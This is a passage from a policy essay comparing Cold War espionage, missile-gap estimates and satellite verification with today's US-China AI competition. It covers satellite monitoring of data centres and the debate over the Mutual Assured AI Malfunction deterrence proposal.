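The analysts had some evidence that the Soviets were not in a hurry. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. In February 1960 the CIA still had not identified any Soviet launch sites. The agencies took the slower testing as a sign that the Soviets had no crash programme, but their projections remained far too high. The CIA had no more than the equivalent of 10 to 12 full-time analysts working on the question.

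New intelligence, including satellite photographs, led the agencies to cut their estimate sharply in September 1961. The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high. It explained that the Soviets had probably chosen to deploy only a few of their bulky first missiles while they developed a smaller one. The Air Force's intelligence chief disagreed and estimated about 50. One of his four reasons was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated it had many missiles, so distrust contributed to the estimate as well as resulting from it.

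The United States had 40 ICBMs in 1961, ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and more than 1,000 by the mid-1960s. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Americans rushed because they thought they were behind, and that the race might not have happened if the Soviets had credibly revealed their real strength. The dates support only part of this argument. Most of the American missiles came after the United States corrected its estimates in 1961, so the mistaken estimates explain the start of the build-up much better than its size. Defence programmes are hard to stop once they have money, factories and supporters in Congress. A 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* says that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, although the CIA had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

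The Soviet force later grew to match part of the forecast. A later estimate by American agencies, published by the US State Department, put it at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964. The American build-up may have encouraged this growth, but the Soviets had been developing the new missile since about 1958.

A similar mistake about AI could last longer. Satellites eventually found the Soviet launch sites, but a photograph of a data centre does not show how capable its models are. Rivals can test many of the best models, because companies sell or publish them. They have the most room to assume the worst about unreleased models and military versions, and they would have more if governments made more of the work secret.

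### What stolen secrets were worth

Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project supplied thousands of pages of technical material. Two of them, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Moscow that the design was genuine. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that spying probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

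The first Soviet nuclear test came about four years after the first American one. Ord estimates that the gap would have been five or six years without spying, which would mean theft removed between a fifth and a third of the American lead. That is less than the halving in the example above. Soviet scientists also used the official account of the American project, published by the United States in August 1945, as a guide.

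The Soviet bomb did more to start the next stage of the race than the discovery that spying had helped Moscow build it. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, two days before British police arrested Fuchs. A few American officials already knew that Fuchs had confessed, but the public did not. The Soviet test had been public knowledge since the previous September.

Stolen model weights could save a thief more time than stolen bomb designs saved the Soviet Union, which still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who copies a model has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a fictional scenario in which the leak of a model's weights leads to a rush to copy and enlarge it at the expense of safety. But a stolen model may fall behind within months as the original developer trains a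 better one, whereas a bomb design stays useful for decades. A single theft would therefore give the thief a large but short-lived gain, unless the thief also took the methods needed to build the next model.

The best measurement of what long-term theft achieves comes from East Germany. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compares the information that East German informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989 with productivity in the industries concerned. It estimates that, without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. According to ITIF (2022), an American think tank, the paper also found that increasing the flow of information by one standard deviation (a common measure of variation) reduced the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points.

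Even so, East Germany remained far behind. According to ITIF's (2020) summary of an earlier version of the study, West German productivity was 3.6 times East Germany's. The East was therefore at about 28 per cent of the western level, and would have been at about 24 per cent without spying. The earlier version estimated a smaller effect, 10.3 per cent, so the exact figure depends on the method. In electronics, it found that spying raised productivity by 41 per cent. The stolen technology also crowded out some of East Germany's own research, according to The Diplomat's *How does industrial espionage affect economic growth* (2017).

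Glitz and Meyersson found that a few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit, and that East German industries already close to the West German frontier gained most. Both findings probably apply to AI. Chinese laboratories are close to the American frontier and have the engineers to use what they obtain, so one good description of a training method might help them more than millions of ordinary documents. The study also found that spying crowded out East Germany's own research. This is a reason to doubt that theft alone can put a country ahead, because a laboratory that relies on copying may neglect the research that would let it overtake. But the study measures industrial productivity over two decades, so it cannot show how much gaining a few months matters in a military race.

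### What can be measured in 2025 and 2026

Public figures on military AI are poor, because most AI spending sits inside larger programmes. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 had a separate line for autonomous systems for the first time, at $13.4 billion. That line includes drones as well as software, so it is misleading to compare it with the $5 billion or so the Pentagon spent on AI research and development in 2020, a comparison that would imply growth of about 18 per cent a year.

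China publishes a total defence budget with almost no breakdown, so outsiders cannot say how much goes to AI. The total grew by 7.2 per cent in 2025, the same rate as in the previous two years. The Trump administration proposed increasing American national defence spending by 13 per cent in fiscal 2026, partly through a one-off spending bill. Wallace's test defines an arms race as spending growth above 10 per cent a year in real terms. The proposed American increase is near that threshold for a single year, and China's steady growth is below it. Because neither figure separates out AI spending, a hidden shift of money towards AI would not show up in either.

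Procurement shows the direction more clearly. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that December it gave its staff a platform for using commercial AI models. China paraded uncrewed aircraft and large underwater drones in Beijing in September 2025, though a parade is little evidence of how many work or how autonomous they are. Plans are also a poor guide to what armed forces have. The Replicator programme, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023, was supposed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but had reportedly delivered only hundreds by then. Among current wars, the one in Ukraine provides the strongest evidence of large-scale AI use.

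If distrust after spying scandals drove this competition, new programmes should follow exposures or failed agreements, but the main American ones do not fit that pattern well. The Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone footage, in 2017, before any AI agreements existed. Officials justified Replicator by pointing to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The contracts of July 2025 do fit, since they came eight months after the exposure of Chinese spying on American telephone networks and during a long gap in AI talks. But they also followed a change of president and two and a half years of rapid progress in commercial AI, either of which could explain them without any spying.

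## When spying steadies a rivalry

The United States closed the missile gap by spying more, without having to trust Moscow. A government that can see its rival's programme can plan for the forces the rival has instead of the largest it can imagine. It can also sign agreements it would otherwise refuse, because it can check compliance itself. Restraint requires less trust when a government expects early warning of cheating, which spies can provide as well as inspectors can.

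The reassurance depends on what the spies find. In 1961 they found that the Soviet threat was smaller than Americans had feared. Soviet leaders were less comforted that October, when the Pentagon's deputy chief, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly announced that the United States was far ahead. Some historians count this announcement among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year.

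### How the 1972 agreements protected satellites

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither provided for inspectors. Each side would check the other's compliance by national technical means, which are a state's own tools for monitoring another state from outside its territory, such as satellites and signals interception.

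In the Interim Agreement, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, each side undertakes to use these means of verification in line with generally recognised principles of international law. Each side also undertakes not to interfere with the other's means, and not to deliberately conceal things in ways that impede verification. The State Department's analysis of the ABM Treaty lists the same two bans, along with a joint commission to consider questions about the treaty.

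The reference to international law left some spying unprotected. Satellites in orbit were protected, but U-2 flights over Soviet territory were not, and neither government promised to leave human agents alone. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could presumably keep the roof, but not add a new one to block the cameras.

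States normally have no duty to tolerate foreign spying. In their 1972 arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted such a duty for one kind of spying, because otherwise neither could have relied on the agreements. They did so discreetly, without mentioning satellites in either text, and the US government did not publicly admit to photographing other countries from orbit until 1978.

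The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellite photographs to check compliance, which restricted what they could limit. The photographs showed missile silos but not the number of warheads inside a missile, and the 1972 Interim Agreement capped only launchers. The United States had also wanted to keep its lead in putting several warheads on one missile. Both countries then fitted missiles with several warheads each.

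*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the records of different ways of checking compliance with arms agreements. The strongest system for limiting American and Soviet or Russian weapons, which combined satellites with declarations and on-site inspections, has no known major failure. Spying also supports agreements that have inspectors, because intelligence agencies tip off the international inspectors who look for secret nuclear sites. Satellites alone caught one serious violation of the ABM Treaty in 1983, when the United States spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

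### Satellites and war

The best statistical evidence that spying can keep the peace comes from Early and Gartzke (2021). *Spying from Space* compares pairs of states with and without reconnaissance satellites between 1950 and 2010, taking account of national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. Militarised disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely when either state had such satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did.

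Early and Gartzke describe satellite reconnaissance as "public" espionage because it keeps working after the target knows about it. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they contrast it with hacking, where the target repairs the weakness once it discovers the intruder. A state that knows satellites are watching cannot count on surprise if it attacks. Its neighbour, knowing this, has less reason to strike first. But a government that secretly learns of a weakness in its rival's defences loses the advantage by mentioning it, so the knowledge is more useful in an attack than in a negotiation.

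This explanation is persuasive, but the statistics are less so. States with satellites differ from other states in many ways, and the first three to have them (the United States, the Soviet Union and China) also had nuclear weapons, so it is hard to tell how much of the caution came from the satellites rather than the weapons.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits the theory poorly. In Good Authority in January 2022, Gartzke and Early wrote that Russia could not surprise Ukraine with a large invasion, and that the size of the force it would need without surprise might make President Putin hesitate. They added that satellites show what a state is doing but not why. Putin invaded the following month. Gartzke and Early replied in 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. That is fair, since one war does not refute a tendency across sixty years. But Putin's choice shows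 that surveillance does little to restrain a leader who is prepared to attack without surprise.

### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

A state that wants to train a frontier model has to gather chips first, much as an army has to gather tanks before it invades. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment. Its computing capacity is about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. These findings could somewhat reassure an American planner who feared that China had secretly caught up.

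The estimate starts with the cooling equipment. The research institute Epoch AI, where Cottier and Bye work, told the news site 404 Media that modern AI data centres need so much cooling that this equipment sits outside or on the roof. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate the power from these, and then work out the likely computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they also use news, building permits and company disclosures. At Horinger, Huawei's own documents indicated what kind of servers it had installed. A government could also use better satellites and intercepted messages.

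Even so, counting what is visible takes a lot of work. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. Its own count, from more than 1,000 sites, is over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Even with better imagery, a planner who relied on the highest published figure could repeat the missile-gap error of overestimating a rival.

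Images also do not show what a building is for. Scher and Thiergart note that satellites probably cannot tell an AI data centre from any other kind. Infrared images help a little, because a data centre's temperature hardly changes during the day. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. Smelters and paper mills draw that much too. Ground sensors can detect underground activity, but they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. A state might also put its chips under the sea, though according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether that is feasible at the scale needed for frontier training.

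Purchases and hiring also leave traces. Baker and colleagues point out that a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips, so its suppliers' records can reveal it. Researchers leave traces in job advertisements, conference programmes and papers, and their absence from these can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

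Satellites can photograph a data center's cooling towers, but they can't detect a better algorithm or a copy of a model's weights. Nor can they show whether a laboratory's models are designing their successors or answering customers' questions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) reports that officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Watching from outside therefore gives a rough upper limit on how much computing a rival can do. That limit is useful to a planner who tends to overestimate the rival, but it becomes a poorer guide to the rival's abilities each time its researchers find a more efficient method.

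### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal for steadying an AI race through spying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

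MAIM assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others. Its rivals would know this and would watch for an attempt. If their spies found one, the rivals would sabotage it, and a state that expected sabotage would have less reason to try. The rivals would begin with mild measures and escalate as needed, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Watching a laboratory's communications is a milder step than stealing its model weights.

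The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. To keep the threat of sabotage credible, both sides would leave their projects open to it, much as the ABM Treaty left both countries open to missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that laboratories would have to keep out terrorists and criminals while still leaving rival states able to see their progress and interfere with it. The defences American laboratories have been building against foreign intelligence services would gradually undermine MAIM.

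In the *AI Frontiers* article, Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither the United States nor China can watch the other well enough. American spies who saw China stockpiling chips might mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance, leading the United States to attack it. They might also miss a new algorithm, and the United States would do nothing. Spying on AI work is difficult because the work is spread over many laboratories, a breakthrough may come too fast for spies to report, and a state may deliberately understate its progress.

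A calculation with invented figures shows how serious the false alarms could be. Suppose a rival makes a bid for dominance in one year out of 20. Suppose also that intelligence analysts recognise nine in ten real bids, and mistake normal work for a bid in one ordinary year out of ten. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32

Two in three alarms would be false. If a second source of the same quality independently reported a bid, the chance that the bid was real would rise to 0.81. MAIM therefore needs several good sources inside a rival's programme, and those sources are also the best placed to steal from the programme.

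*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, leaving time to react, and they want inspections and other transparency measures to supplement spying. Their reply is only partly convincing, because although states would misread each other without MAIM too, a policy of sabotaging threatening projects makes each misreading more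 dangerous.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis points out that the plan for transparency is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but a state cannot threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect them. AI also improves gradually, so a rival could approach full automation of AI research in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no state has tested where the line is. That example is weaker than it looks, because a government notices when its power grid fails but may not notice when another country automates AI research.

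Sabotage might also achieve too little. If a model is damaged, developers can return to a saved copy, and Abecassis had not yet seen a war game in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, halted AI development. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would still help, because a state that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by persisting.

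The attacker also takes a risk. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Most governments also regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that the threat deters only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and some may not.

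Both sides of this debate expect MAIM to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would hold for some years, until states could verify a more stable arrangement. Others would rather reduce the need to watch rivals so closely. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough, so that it would have less to fear from missing signs of one.

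### What separates steadying from damaging spying

Four features seem to decide which effect spying has.

- **Remote or intrusive.** A satellite cannot damage what it photographs, while a hacker who has entered a network may be able to. The difference may shrink, because better AI analysis will extract more secrets from the same data, as Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns.
- **Watching or taking.** Watching leaves a rival's lead as it was. Theft narrows the lead, which in most of the race models makes both sides less careful.
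- **Accepted or denied.** A state that knows it is under observation, and tolerates it, can adjust its behaviour. Spying that a government hides or denies informs only the spy until its exposure starts a quarrel.
- **Balanced or one-sided.** If only one side can see, the other still has to guess high.

Two recent cases and one hypothetical case test these conditions.

| | Satellite images of Horinger | Reading a laboratory's internal messages | Distilling American models |
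|---|---|---|---|
| Remote or intrusive | Remote | Intrusive | Remote |
| Watching or taking | Watching | Watching, unless the messages contain methods | Taking |
| Accepted or denied | Tolerated | Denied | China denies any wrongdoing |
| Balanced or one-sided | Both countries can do it | Probably easier for China | Mostly Chinese companies copying American models |
| Likely effect | Steadying | Either | Damaging |

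The distillation case shows that spying remotely is not enough to keep a rivalry steady. The Chinese companies did not break into anything, but their copying still added to the pressure for tighter export controls. The most important of the four conditions is probably whether spies only observe or also take things. One defender of MAIM disagrees in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, and counts stealing model weights as a form of sabotage because it narrows a dangerous gap. This may be true for the state that is behind, but the state that is ahead will respond by restricting access to its laboratories, and its rival will then see less.

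MAIM most needs spying that reads a laboratory's messages, because these could reveal AI recursively improving itself, which satellites would miss. This is also the hardest case, because the victim may mistake the spying for theft. Arnold judges in AI Frontiers that China has better access to its rival's laboratories than the United States does, since American laboratories guard their secrets poorly and Chinese companies have close ties to their government. The models that Chinese companies publish partly offset this disadvantage for the United States.

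How evenly matched rivals are also affects whether their governments will formally agree to this monitoring. Daley considers a deal in which each side warns the other of large training runs without limiting them. This suits rivals who expect to stay evenly matched. A state that believes a lead could become permanent has no reason to join, because it would lose by giving warning.

Under a less demanding rule, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet arms agreements, the American and Chinese governments could promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide new data centres from them, while leaving existing buildings as they are. None of their 2026 agreements includes such a promise. It might benefit the Americans more than the Chinese, because American building permits and company accounts are already largely public, while several of China's largest data-centre owners have never listed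 on a stock exchange.
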